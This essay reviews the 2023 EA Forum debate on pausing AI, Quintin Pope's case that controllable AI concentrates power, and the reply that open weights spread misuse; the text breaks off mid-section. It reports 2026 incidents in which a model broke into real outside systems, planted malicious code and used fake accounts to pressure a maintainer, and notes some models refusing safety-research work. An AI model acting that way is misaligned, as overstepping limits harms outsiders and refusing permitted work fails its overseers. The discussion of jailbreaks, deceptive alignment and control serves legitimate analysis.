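# Quintin Pope's argument that AI centralizes power, and the reply from proliferation

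## The September 2023 debate on pausing AI

In September 2023, a group of researchers and campaigners debated on the Effective Altruism Forum whether to pause development of the most powerful AI systems. The Forum is the discussion site for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, many of whom count AI among the gravest risks of the century. Nearly everyone in the debate agreed that advanced AI is dangerous, but that left open whether it is more dangerous in few hands or in many. If only a few companies or governments have very capable AI, they may gain irreversible power over everyone else. If anyone can have it, so can people who want to do harm. A pause could increase either danger, and it is not obvious which. Quintin Pope, then at Oregon State University, wrote the debate's main warning about concentrating AI in few hands.

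People outside the Forum have had the same worry. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, warns that rules on AI models themselves could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes concentration of power, in a few organisations or in the AI itself, as a possible "default path" because the best systems keep getting bigger and more expensive.

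### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. In September 2023 the standard example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model, and it matters here mainly because people can measure it. Nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, but the developer knows roughly how much compute the training will take, and a government can find out who owns large numbers of specialised chips. A *pause* is a halt, voluntary or enforced, to training models above some level of capability or compute.

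*Centralization* is the concentration of AI capability, and the power it gives, in a few companies or governments. *Proliferation* is the spread of powerful AI to many actors, including some who would misuse it. Both can happen at once. For example, thousands of people could have a model good enough for serious fraud while two companies have a far better one.

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them (*open weights*) so that anyone can copy, run and alter the model. Suppose a man wants help writing threatening letters to his neighbour. If he uses a company's chatbot, the model may refuse, and the company may keep a record of what he typed and can close his account. If he has downloaded the weights to his own computer, nobody else sees the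 request, he can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the company cannot recall the file. Open weights also benefit users with better motives, because no company can raise the price of their copy, change it or cut them off.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, set off the public argument with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. A week later, Hendrix's *AI Researchers, Executives Call for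 Pause on Training New Systems* (2023) reported more than 1,000 signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The count on the letter's page has since reached 31,810.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter said that the decision whether to build machines that might one day replace us "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It said less about how a pause would affect which developers were ahead. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) addresses the objection that a pause would let other countries catch up. It replies that the pause would affect only the very largest training runs and that six months is too short for anyone else to catch up, but it gives no figures. Even if the reply is right about six months, it does not apply to a pause of several years,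 which is closer to what the pause's supporters in the September debate had in mind.

The same FAQs suggest using the total computation in a training run to estimate how powerful the resulting model will be, so that a pause could apply above some threshold. Most later proposals work this way. The Future of Life Institute has since made a stronger demand. Its September 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which it lists with 134,015 signatories, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support.

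### The debate and its five kinds of pause

Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism announced the Forum debate on 8 September 2023. He invited eleven people to write as individuals, in a format loosely based on Cato Unbound, an online magazine that publishes an essay followed by other writers' responses. Three posts opened the debate on 16 September, others followed at about one a day, and participants could comment on each other's posts. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, the list of posts, has contributions from nine of the eleven invitees, all except Buck Shlegeris of the research organisation Redwood Research and an anonymous professor.

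On 10 October the writer Scott Alexander published a summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023). He found some agreement on what a successful pause would require. Governments would ban frontier models, for example any model that takes more compute to train than GPT-4 did. Smaller models would stay legal, or would go through an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Governments would enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export them. The participants disagreed about nearly everything else, including whether this could work, whether it would do any good, and when to start and stop. Alexander sorted their opinions into five groups.

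Under the *simple pause*, which the open letter proposed, companies would stop training for six months or somewhat longer and then resume. The organisers could find nobody to argue for it. Alexander thought the letter was a compromise that people had signed to show support for some other position. The objections to the simple pause are also raised against longer pauses. One is *compute overhang*: chips keep improving while training is stopped, so when the pause ends, companies can leap to models they would otherwise have reached in steps. Steps are safer because researchers can find the faults in a modest system before a much stronger one exists. Another objection is that a pause most hurts those who obey it. If American labs stop and Chinese labs do not, or careful companies stop and careless ones do not, the people the pause's supporters trust most lose their lead. The benefit of the simple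 pause is six more months for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

A *surgical pause* is timed to be as useful as possible. Alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so the pause should start just before dangerous AI arrives and end just before the leader loses its lead. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the pause should last just under two years. This assumes that a particular party ought to stay ahead. The plan also requires someone to know how near the danger is and how long the lead is, and Alexander concedes that perhaps nobody knows either of these.

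One participant in the debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, wanted development to halt when tests found dangerous abilities in a model. Another, Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts, thought that the value of slowing AI depends on who slows and when. Stein-Perlman's *How to think about slowing AI* (2023) rates as "great" both a strong global treaty and a joint slowdown by all the leading labs shortly before the critical systems arrive. It rates a US moratorium in 2023 as bad because it would increase the number of leading labs, especially outside the United States, and the new leaders would probably care less about safety than the old ones.

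A *regulatory pause* lasts until governments have built an institution that can judge new models. David Manheim, of the research organisation ALTER, argued for one in *What's in a Pause?* (2023). He wanted states to negotiate a moratorium together, because he thought a company or country that stopped alone would mostly help the least responsible developers. He did not want an immediate short pause, which he thought nobody could monitor, let alone enforce. While states negotiated, each country should pass a law that would, from 2025, ban any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it. He left negotiators to decide whether to ban the open release of models. Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy proposed a US agency to license the most advanced systems, with the power to order a halt in an emergency.

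Alexander's own defence of regulators is backhanded. They do prevent bad things, he argues, at the price of preventing most good things too, and someone who fears the end of the world should take that bargain. His chief example is American nuclear power, with no major accident since 1975 and hardly any new plants. (The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island was in 1979, so the record is less clean than he makes it.)

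Some people think only a *total stop* will do, because they expect an AI to deceive its regulators or think that a sufficiently powerful one would be dangerous even inside a test. Alexander puts Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in this group, although Bensinger agrees with much of Manheim's plan in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), including a multilateral agreement to halt large training runs. Alexander also connects Holly Elmore with the group. She argued that activists should take the case for a pause to the general public, and she was preparing a protest at Meta's San Francisco office. A notice on EA Forum's *AI moratorium* page describes it as a protest against "irreversible proliferation". A total stop gets harder to maintain every year as chips and training methods improve, and eventually a laptop may be enough to train a cutting-edge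 model. A government would then have to restrict ordinary computers or give up. Alexander could imagine a stop gaining a few decades.

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a group known for publishing open models, argued for the remaining position, *no pause*. She expected a pause to backfire, partly by moving research to less careful countries. Matthew Barnett of the research institute Epoch AI is harder to classify. He was unsure about a brief pause but feared that it might become indefinite, which he thought only something like a global police state could sustain.

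The five groups are Alexander's own classification, and Elmore objected to it. She wrote to him that most of the people campaigning for a pause want a long one, which would give either alignment research or regulation time to succeed, and that he had relied too much on their opponents when he distinguished a "mere" pause from a regulatory one. She had reason to complain, because if nobody in the debate defended the simple pause, some of the most serious objections were aimed at a proposal that no participant supported.

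Manheim made a similar complaint in the comments under Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). He accused her of attacking a straw man, a temporary pause in a few countries, when he had proposed national measures as a prelude to an international regime. Belrose replied that calling a measure a stop-gap does not ensure that an international regime will follow, and that they were debating what happens if it never does. Her reply seems fair, since she was asking how the negotiations would probably end and Manheim had described the outcome he wanted.

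In the same comments, another Forum user, Gerald Monroe, argued that the history of nuclear weapons proves states will not give up a decisive technology. Manheim drew the opposite lesson, arguing that treaties had kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been. Exchanges like these were rare. "Most people posted their manifesto and went home," Alexander wrote, and he named Belrose's comment section as the exception. EA Forum's comment counts support this, with 167 under her post and 16 under Pope's.

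### Pope's post

Pope's contribution, "AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse", appeared on 21 September. Alexander found him "skew to most of the other people in this debate". Most of the others were arguing about whether AI systems would escape human control. Manheim concluded from the debate that the participants differed mainly in their predictions, and that those who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause. Pope shared this optimism and expected AI systems to obey, but he was alarmed that they might obey a dictator or a corporation that can turn money and political power directly into loyal intelligence.

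Pope held that a pause can reduce or increase centralization, depending on whom it binds, so his post does not argue against every pause. According to Alexander's summary, Pope would support rules that help small labs catch up with big ones or that limit uses of AI that concentrate power, and would oppose rules that gather AI into a few large, supposedly safer companies. Belrose may have helped give readers the impression that the post argues against every pause. She opposed even a successful global pause because enforcing it might bring permanent tyranny, and she referred readers to Pope's and Barnett's posts on that point.

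Pope's concern conflicts most directly with Stein-Perlman's. Stein-Perlman considered it lucky that the leading labs of 2023 were safety-conscious and concentrated in America, and he thought a small number of leaders who trusted one another were more likely to avoid a race. Pope worried about having only a small number of leaders. A pause that let new competitors reach the frontier would therefore be a drawback in Stein-Perlman's view, but it would reduce the centralization that concerned Pope.

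## Pope's argument that AI concentrates power

Pope gives his reasons for fearing centralization in roughly this order, though the numbering is not his:

1. AIs are easier to control than people.
2. Building the most capable AI favours those who are already rich.
3. Governments, companies and wealthy people will therefore be able to turn money directly into loyal intelligence.
4. Today a ruler needs people who are willing to obey, and a company needs skilled people, who are scarce. Loyal AI weakens both limits.
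5. Beyond a certain level of centralization, societies probably do not recover.

Pope spent most of the post defending the claim about control, which he expected readers to doubt much more than the claim about money.

### How to control an AI

Pope divides the means of control into prompting, training and direct intervention on cognition, and argues that each works better on AIs than on people.

*Prompting* is changing what someone sees or hears so that they act differently. People prompt each other with offers of trade, threats, arguments and emotional appeals. An AI's developer decides everything the AI sees, and can try many prompts without the AI knowing about the others. With access to the model's internals, the developer can often have a computer search for the prompt that sways that model most. Nobody faces consequences for lying to an AI or threatening it.

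*Training* means changing how someone learns. Parents, schools and governments try to do this to people, but the results are crude because they control only a small part of a person's experience and cannot choose what the brain finds rewarding. An AI developer can choose all the training data, set the reward for each action and test the result in millions of situations.

*Direct intervention* means changing someone's thinking as it happens. There are few good ways to do this to people (Pope's example is getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable), and most of them are illegal. An employer may not put electrodes in an employee's brain to make her more devoted to her job, but developers routinely do the equivalent to AIs.

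Pope also expects research on controlling AIs to move much faster than research on controlling people. A researcher can restore an AI to its original state after each experiment, so one experiment doesn't affect the next. AIs are also cheaper subjects than humans and cannot sue. Spending $50 million to make one person perfectly obedient would be a bad investment, but a developer could apply the same process to every copy of an AI. People also approve of research on controlling AIs, while those who study how to control humans have to present their work as marketing or political consulting.

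Most of this argument seems right for a model in a laboratory, but less so for a deployed one. A surveillance system has to read messages written by the people it monitors, so its owner no longer controls all of its inputs. Copying a model also has a drawback for the owner, because every copy has the same faults, whereas a million soldiers are unlikely to misread an order in the same way.

### Jailbreaks and other objections

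The most familiar evidence in 2023 that AIs are hard to control was the *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a company trains its model never to insult people. Users who want insults write elaborate prompts until they get them. The company trains the model again, the users write new prompts, and so on. Pope replies that the model usually obeys whoever most recently applied a method of control. Both developers and users control it, at different times. He says that concluding from this contest that AIs are inherently hard to control is like watching table tennis and concluding that the balls have an inherent tendency to reverse direction.

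I think this is a good answer to the charge that AIs are uncontrollable, but it weakens the rest of his argument. If a model obeys whoever controlled it last, its owner cannot rely on it once other people can access it. Pope's dictator would have to keep everyone else away from his most trusted systems, which is possible for AIs that do planning but difficult for AI police that deal with the public.

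Another objection is that humans have thousands of years of practice in controlling one another and already share many values. Pope largely accepted this but replied that AIs might already have reached rough parity with humans. Employers got more value from a remote human worker than from GPT-4, but he attributed this mostly to GPT-4's lack of ability, and he noted that GPT-4 spent nearly all its time working for OpenAI without pay. He also thought its moral judgements were plausibly about as good as the median person's, citing a comparison of its answers to moral questions with people's. Even if AIs were still behind, humans' head start would matter in the long run only if research could not close the gap, and he saw no sign of that.

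Pope briefly addresses three more arguments that AI would be uncontrollable. *Deceptive alignment* is the worry that an AI will behave well in training only as a means to some hidden goal. Pope thinks this unlikely because training favours the shortest route to a solution, and behaving well for the sake of a hidden goal is less direct. He rejects comparisons with biological evolution because evolution's alarming results had causes that AI training lacks. He also doubts that competition among AIs will produce hostile ones, since natural selection is a far weaker force than the step-by-step adjustment of a model in training.

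In later comments, Pope defended his view of deceptive alignment against the *counting argument* that a model with a hidden goal is more likely than an honest one, because many possible hidden goals would lead a model to do well in training. He answered that, by the same reasoning, one could expect an image generator to draw a llama internally and erase it before drawing what the user wanted, because there are many possible llamas. He argued that one should count possible networks instead of possible llamas. Every extra computation constrains the network's parameters, so fewer possible networks contain the detour than go straight to the task. He added that models that had learned "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A", and so were poor candidates for elaborate hidden scheming.

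### Turning money into loyalty

The claim that AI favours the rich is easier to defend. AIs become more capable when developers make them bigger, train them longer on more data, or let them use more compute when they run. All of this costs money, and Pope says this is why OpenAI changed from a pure nonprofit to a capped-profit company. He expected a few large organisations to keep building the most powerful systems.

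Pope conceded one important force against centralization, which he took from the economics writer Noah Smith. Running a model costs far less than training it, so once a model has learned a skill, it can cheaply provide that skill to one more person. A powerful organisation then gains less from employing most of the people who have the skill. Pope thought this would be one of the most significant limits on centralization. He was less impressed by the idea that small specialised models will outcompete large ones, because he expected such models to behave like ordinary software, which he thought had centralized power somewhat overall.

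Recent evidence on the concession is mixed. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of findings from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, so on this measure skills are spreading faster. But UK AISI also found that giving agents more compute at the time of use changes their measured abilities and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Two people with the same model may therefore have different capabilities if one can afford to run it for much longer, which makes cheap access a weaker equaliser than it looked in 2023.

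Pope argues that once money buys intelligence that is also extremely loyal, wealth and power can accumulate in ways that earlier societies did not allow. Every human being has roughly human intelligence, which he calls an "artificial" allocation of basic intelligence to everyone. A billionaire can hire a thousand people but cannot make himself a thousand times cleverer, and the people he hires have opinions of their own.

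Pope's two examples depend on the kind of country a person lives in. In a free country, the worst case he describes is personalized manipulation. An attacker builds a model that imitates how a particular person learns and changes their mind, uses it to find experiences that would shift that person's beliefs as desired, and then arranges those experiences. Pope doubted that any language model of the time could imitate a person well enough, but he thought that building one that could would require no more than GPT-4's level of ability.

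The other illustration is simpler and, to me, more convincing. An unfree government could have AI read everyone's communications and decide whom to imprison. Secret police have never had enough people to read everything, but AI is cheap enough to read nearly all of it. Pope thought GPT-4 could already detect forbidden opinions well enough, and that the remaining obstacles were mostly in collecting and processing the data. People have since tried to use commercial models for surveillance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists surveillance in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) among seven areas of malicious use it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An AI company could not block a government that used its own model.

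Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar developed the argument about loyalty most fully in their 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups. A coup has always required many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. They identify three dangers: leaders could make AI workforces loyal to themselves alone, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) illustrates exclusive access with a hypothetical executive who shares unrestricted use of the company's next AI system with a few trusted researchers and gradually begins using it for personal ends.

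These are scenarios, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. They do give a reason why societies might not recover, which Pope's post mostly lacks. Pope asserts this in a single sentence and qualifies it with "probably". Dictatorships have often ended when soldiers would not fire or officials changed sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies could make non-democratic regimes more stable. It also describes how a country or company could make a temporary lead permanent, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation while it still has the influence to do so. The case for irreversibility thus depends on obedience, because a dictatorship whose automated soldiers can refuse orders has the same weakness as earlier ones.

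### Will control last?

A commenter on Pope's post argued that AIs had become more controllable only because they were still too weak to resist, and that the trend would reverse as soon as a system could reverse it. The commenter added that the features that make an AI easy for people to control would also make it easy for the AI to control itself. Pope replied that humans are not confined in the way AIs are, so even an imperfectly confined AI is more controlled than a human. He agreed that AIs would be good at controlling AIs, and counted this as another cause of centralization. He also argued that any wants or hostility an AI has come from its training data, apart from a small contribution from the model's design, so developers who do not want an AI that is able and inclined to escape should not train it on data that makes it so.

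The commenter still objected that a model that predicts text well enough could work out hostile behaviour that never appeared in its data. Another reader thought the two were addressing different questions, with one asking what an AI could do if it wanted to escape and the other asking how hard it would be to make an AI want what people want. I agree with that reader. Pope made a testable forecast about what AIs can be made to want.

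Pope wrote that even very simple alignment techniques would most likely "just work" on superhuman AIs. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. He noted that each new OpenAI assistant, up to GPT-4, had been more robustly aligned than the last, and he saw no strong reason to expect that trend to reverse suddenly.

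The behavior of AI models in 2026 has been a hard test of this forecast. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran the model from points within the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

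The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it was testing models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. When the institute replayed the scenario in simulation, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

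The most awkward finding for Pope comes from the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Pope had judged GPT-4's values partly by its answers to moral questions. If a model can correctly say that an action is harmful and then take it anyway, such answers are weak evidence of how it will act.

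The steady improvement that Pope pointed to has also not continued on at least one measure. UK AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

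Some evidence also supports Pope, including work from the same company. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with an older Claude model that misbehaved in 22% of tests built around fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail someone. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only reduced this to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers matched their best results with a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user who faced a dilemma. Those conversations looked nothing like the tests, so the model had apparently learned something more general than how to pass them. It also did better on a separate, broader assessment.

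That result supports Pope's belief that developers have many ways to influence models and can learn to use them. It doesn't support his belief that simple methods are enough, since the most obvious one, showing the model the right behaviour, worked badly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This improvement weakens Pope's argument from the models that could not infer "B is A" from "A is B", because that argument relied on unwritten reasoning staying weak compared with a model's other abilities. The improvement does not show that models are scheming.

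I think Pope was too optimistic about how easy AI would be to control, but the commenter's prediction of deliberate resistance has not come true in these cases either. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models for sabotage of AI safety research and found no confirmed instances, although two of the models often refused to do the work. Control in late 2026 is partial, because models mostly pursue the task they are given but do not reliably respect the limits people expected them to observe.

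### If control is only partial

Having only partial control over AI weakens Pope's argument only somewhat, because he was comparing AI with people, who are not fully controllable either. Soldiers desert and clerks leak documents. A ruler gains from replacing them with AI if it is more dependable at the same job, even if it sometimes goes wrong.

In the 2026 incidents, the models were too willing to harm outsiders for the sake of an assigned task. That failure is alarming for safety, but it would not trouble a dictator much. Officials get in a dictator's way when they see that an order will hurt innocent people and refuse to carry it out. A model that can state in its output that an action will harm real people, and then takes that action anyway, is closer to what he wants. The refusals that Souly and colleagues observed would be a nuisance to him, but an owner with full access to a model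 can try to train them away.

How reliable AI must be for Pope's argument to work depends on the task. Mass surveillance can work despite many mistakes, because each decision is small and a government that imprisons people for their opinions can accept imprisoning some of the wrong people. A coup would require much more reliability, because the plotters would have to trust AI with long operations in conditions they could not rehearse, and one bad misreading of the situation might expose them. Pope's surveillance example therefore needs only the kind of control over AI that already exists, while more extreme kinds of centralization need better control.

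Someone may try to seize power with AI that he only partly controls, either because he overestimates his control or because he fears that a rival will move first. If he succeeds, he will have replaced the soldiers and officials who could have refused his orders, and he would need those same people if the AI stopped obeying him.

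## The reply that spreading powerful AI spreads misuse

One reader of Pope's post asked whether he would go as far as having developers publish the most powerful AI for anyone to use, or was only arguing on the margin. The reader thought publishing it would be a disaster, because terrorist groups and dictatorships would have it too. Pope answered that he was mainly worried about a large and fast shift towards centralization. He placed present societies near the decentralized end of a scale and feared that AI could push them far towards the other end. He said he was "not advocating for driving all the way to the left", meaning to full decentralization.

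This shows what Pope wanted, but not whether he agreed with the reader's prediction or which models he would keep closed. His post offers a hint, since one of his policy goals was to prevent "long-lasting, extreme disparities" between the AI the public can use and the AI reserved for the wealthy, political elites and security services. Keeping a model closed for some months while people prepare for it would not obviously violate that goal.

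The reader's two examples also differ. A terrorist group cannot train a frontier model, so publishing one gives the group something it could not otherwise have. A large dictatorship can train its own model or steal one, but a small dictatorship may be able to do neither. Open weights would then give it the tool Pope feared most, an automated censor that no foreign company can switch off. Spreading AI among countries can therefore concentrate power inside some of them, which Pope's single scale does not show.

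### The protest against Meta

The worry about open release was public before Pope's post. Two days earlier, on 19 September 2023, Elmore (2023), in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, invited people to protest outside Meta's office. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models and planned to keep publishing new ones. In a notice carried by insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), Elmore said that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, even if the model turns out to be unsafe. She wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate medicines and aeroplanes, requiring developers to make it safe before release.

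Matthew Barnett planned to attend, although he described himself as "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now". He did not think the Llama models were dangerous yet, but he expected that if Meta kept publishing its models, terrorists would eventually be able to use them, and that a single biological attack would probably outweigh all the good the releases had done. His position is consistent because restricting who may have a model's weights is separate from restricting who may train one.

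Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to Elmore's statement that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". He expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm, and he feared that people who raised false alarms now would be less credible when they proposed policies against extinction. He advised Elmore to protest the policy of releasing weights on the grounds of what future models might do. She replied that current models were unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that later ones would be worse. Barnett's reasons for attending fit Ngo's complaint better than hers.

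### How open weights could lead to catastrophe

The argument behind the protest begins with the fact that people who have a model's weights can train away its refusals. With Llama 2, as insideHPC notes, they did not need to, because Meta had also released a base version without safety training. Pope's own account of jailbreaks supports this part of the argument, because the user always has the last control over a model once its developer has published the weights.

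Release is also permanent, as Elmore pointed out. The amount of harm then depends on the worst users, and a few of them can do great harm if attacking takes much less effort than defending.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang defend that last condition in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group guided by AI could do far more damage, especially with a pathogen, which copies itself and spreads while researchers are still looking for a cure. In cybersecurity, they point to slow patching. A web browser gets frequent updates, but a power grid may run the same flawed software for years because it cannot stop operating or because the software's maker no longer exists.

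They conclude that technologies that favour defence should spread widely, and that states should restrict those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. One of their proposals is an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. This is much narrower than a ban on open models and is compatible with Ngo's judgement of the 2023 Llama models.

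### Could other defences do the job?

Even if attacks take few resources, governments could defend against them instead of limiting access to the models. A reader discussing Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the most thorough case against relying on such defences. The reader considers superintelligent AI, which could design new weapons with little effort or money, and examines the main alternatives to limiting access.

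*Hardening* means making targets more difficult to attack. The reader thinks hardening would have to work against every cheap weapon that such an AI could design. One possible weapon is mirror life, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Even if every weapon had a defence, people would need time to install the defences everywhere, and attackers could use a published model in the meantime.

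Deterrence has worked for nuclear weapons partly because so few states have them. If thousands of groups could build something as destructive, some would want to use it and others would misjudge their opponents.

Controlling materials works for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, but an engineered organism might need only ordinary laboratory supplies. Preventing mirror life could then require a government to watch every laboratory on earth. The reader argues that a government with that power might as well use it to limit access to the AI.

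The reader concludes that someone must stop others from building or obtaining these systems, and that some concentration of power is therefore necessary, because whoever does this must be stronger than those they police. Another participant agreed that some concentration is probably necessary but was unsure how much.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* goes further. It predicts that the American and Chinese governments will take over the first laboratories that build superintelligence and then stop everyone else from building it. It argues that this might turn out acceptably for most people, because AI would make goods so abundant that even slightly generous rulers could give everyone a very good life. A commenter replied that powerful people also enjoy dominating others. In the commenter's view, ordinary people gained political power when firearms let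 a peasant shoot a knight, so cheap weapons are a good thing. North Korea's citizens have nothing to threaten their rulers with, even though those rulers can threaten foreign enemies with nuclear weapons.

The commenter is right that people's material comfort would be insecure if they couldn't defend it. But the comparison with firearms only works for weapons people can aim. A peasant could shoot a knight without killing the rest of the village, whereas an engineered pandemic would kill other peasants too.

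The argument from Hadshar's discussion has a different weakness. The reader rejects hardening because one failure could be fatal, but a single leaked model could be fatal too. The reader also accepts that governments would have to keep expanding their surveillance as training became cheaper. The argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on any one defence, but a much weaker reason to think that limits on models would hold. The reader grants that hardening is useful, since better defences raise the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish.

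Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to limit the spread of dangerous AI without giving any single government a monopoly, because they think rivals would attack any project that sought one. They expect powerful states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, and they would use nonproliferation against terrorists and other rogue actors. States would track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and chips could disable themselves if smugglers moved them. Companies would protect model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against the best foreign spies, a defense they think could take years of extreme effort. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it.

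This plan would still leave the strongest AI with a few governments and companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention the fear that chip controls would concentrate power, but only as a claim by people who want no restrictions, and they dismiss that whole position on national security grounds. Pope's question about what a government might do to its own citizens needs a separate answer.

### The case for leaving models open

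Jeremy Howard gave one of the fullest defences of openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, two months before the Forum debate. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can make incapable of harm. He argues that regulators who insist on safety will therefore have to keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service. The few with full access will then have a great advantage over everyone else, and anyone ambitious will try to join them by theft, bribery, or spending about $100 million (his 2023 estimate) to train their own model.

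Howard claims that restrictions will both fail and concentrate power, because he expects them to bind everyone except the rich and the unscrupulous. He would instead regulate dangerous uses and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. He admits that securing every benchtop DNA printer might be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller than policing the world's computers.

He also argues that most people are not "Bad Guys" and would use powerful models to create and protect. This is a reasonable answer for fraud or hacking, where many defenders can share what they learn, but a poor one for pathogens, because if one person starts a pandemic, a million well-meaning users can limit the harm only if they produce a defence in time.

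The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes the economic case in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), a set of short stories. In one, a law forbids unlicensed models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The useful open models disappear in 2025, and everyone has to buy AI from the large companies, whose profits double. The three largest eventually make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States. 1a3orn means the stories to illustrate patterns, not to forecast, and grants that open models have disadvantages. The mechanism is still credible, because companies that face less competition can charge more and spend the money on better AI.

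Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue for *resilience*, a society's capacity to limit harm from any source and recover from it. They expect AI to change the world slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They think nonproliferation cannot last, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think nonproliferation creates a shared weakness. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows.

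Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting dangerous materials and equipment works against bioterrorism whether or not the attacker has AI. The reader in Hadshar's discussion expects such controls to fail, but is thinking of weapons designed by a superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect. They concede that if they are wrong, promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course. A government that changed course could stop future releases but could not recall models already released.

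Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They point to programs that search for software flaws automatically, which have far outperformed unaided people for years and which anyone can download. Defenders benefited most, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the arrival of the internet was rougher, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly. Their preferred policy thus depends on public investment that they say has so far been underwhelming.

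### How far behind are open models?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that nonproliferation can delay the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most, because open models lag so little behind closed ones. Several groups have measured the gap.

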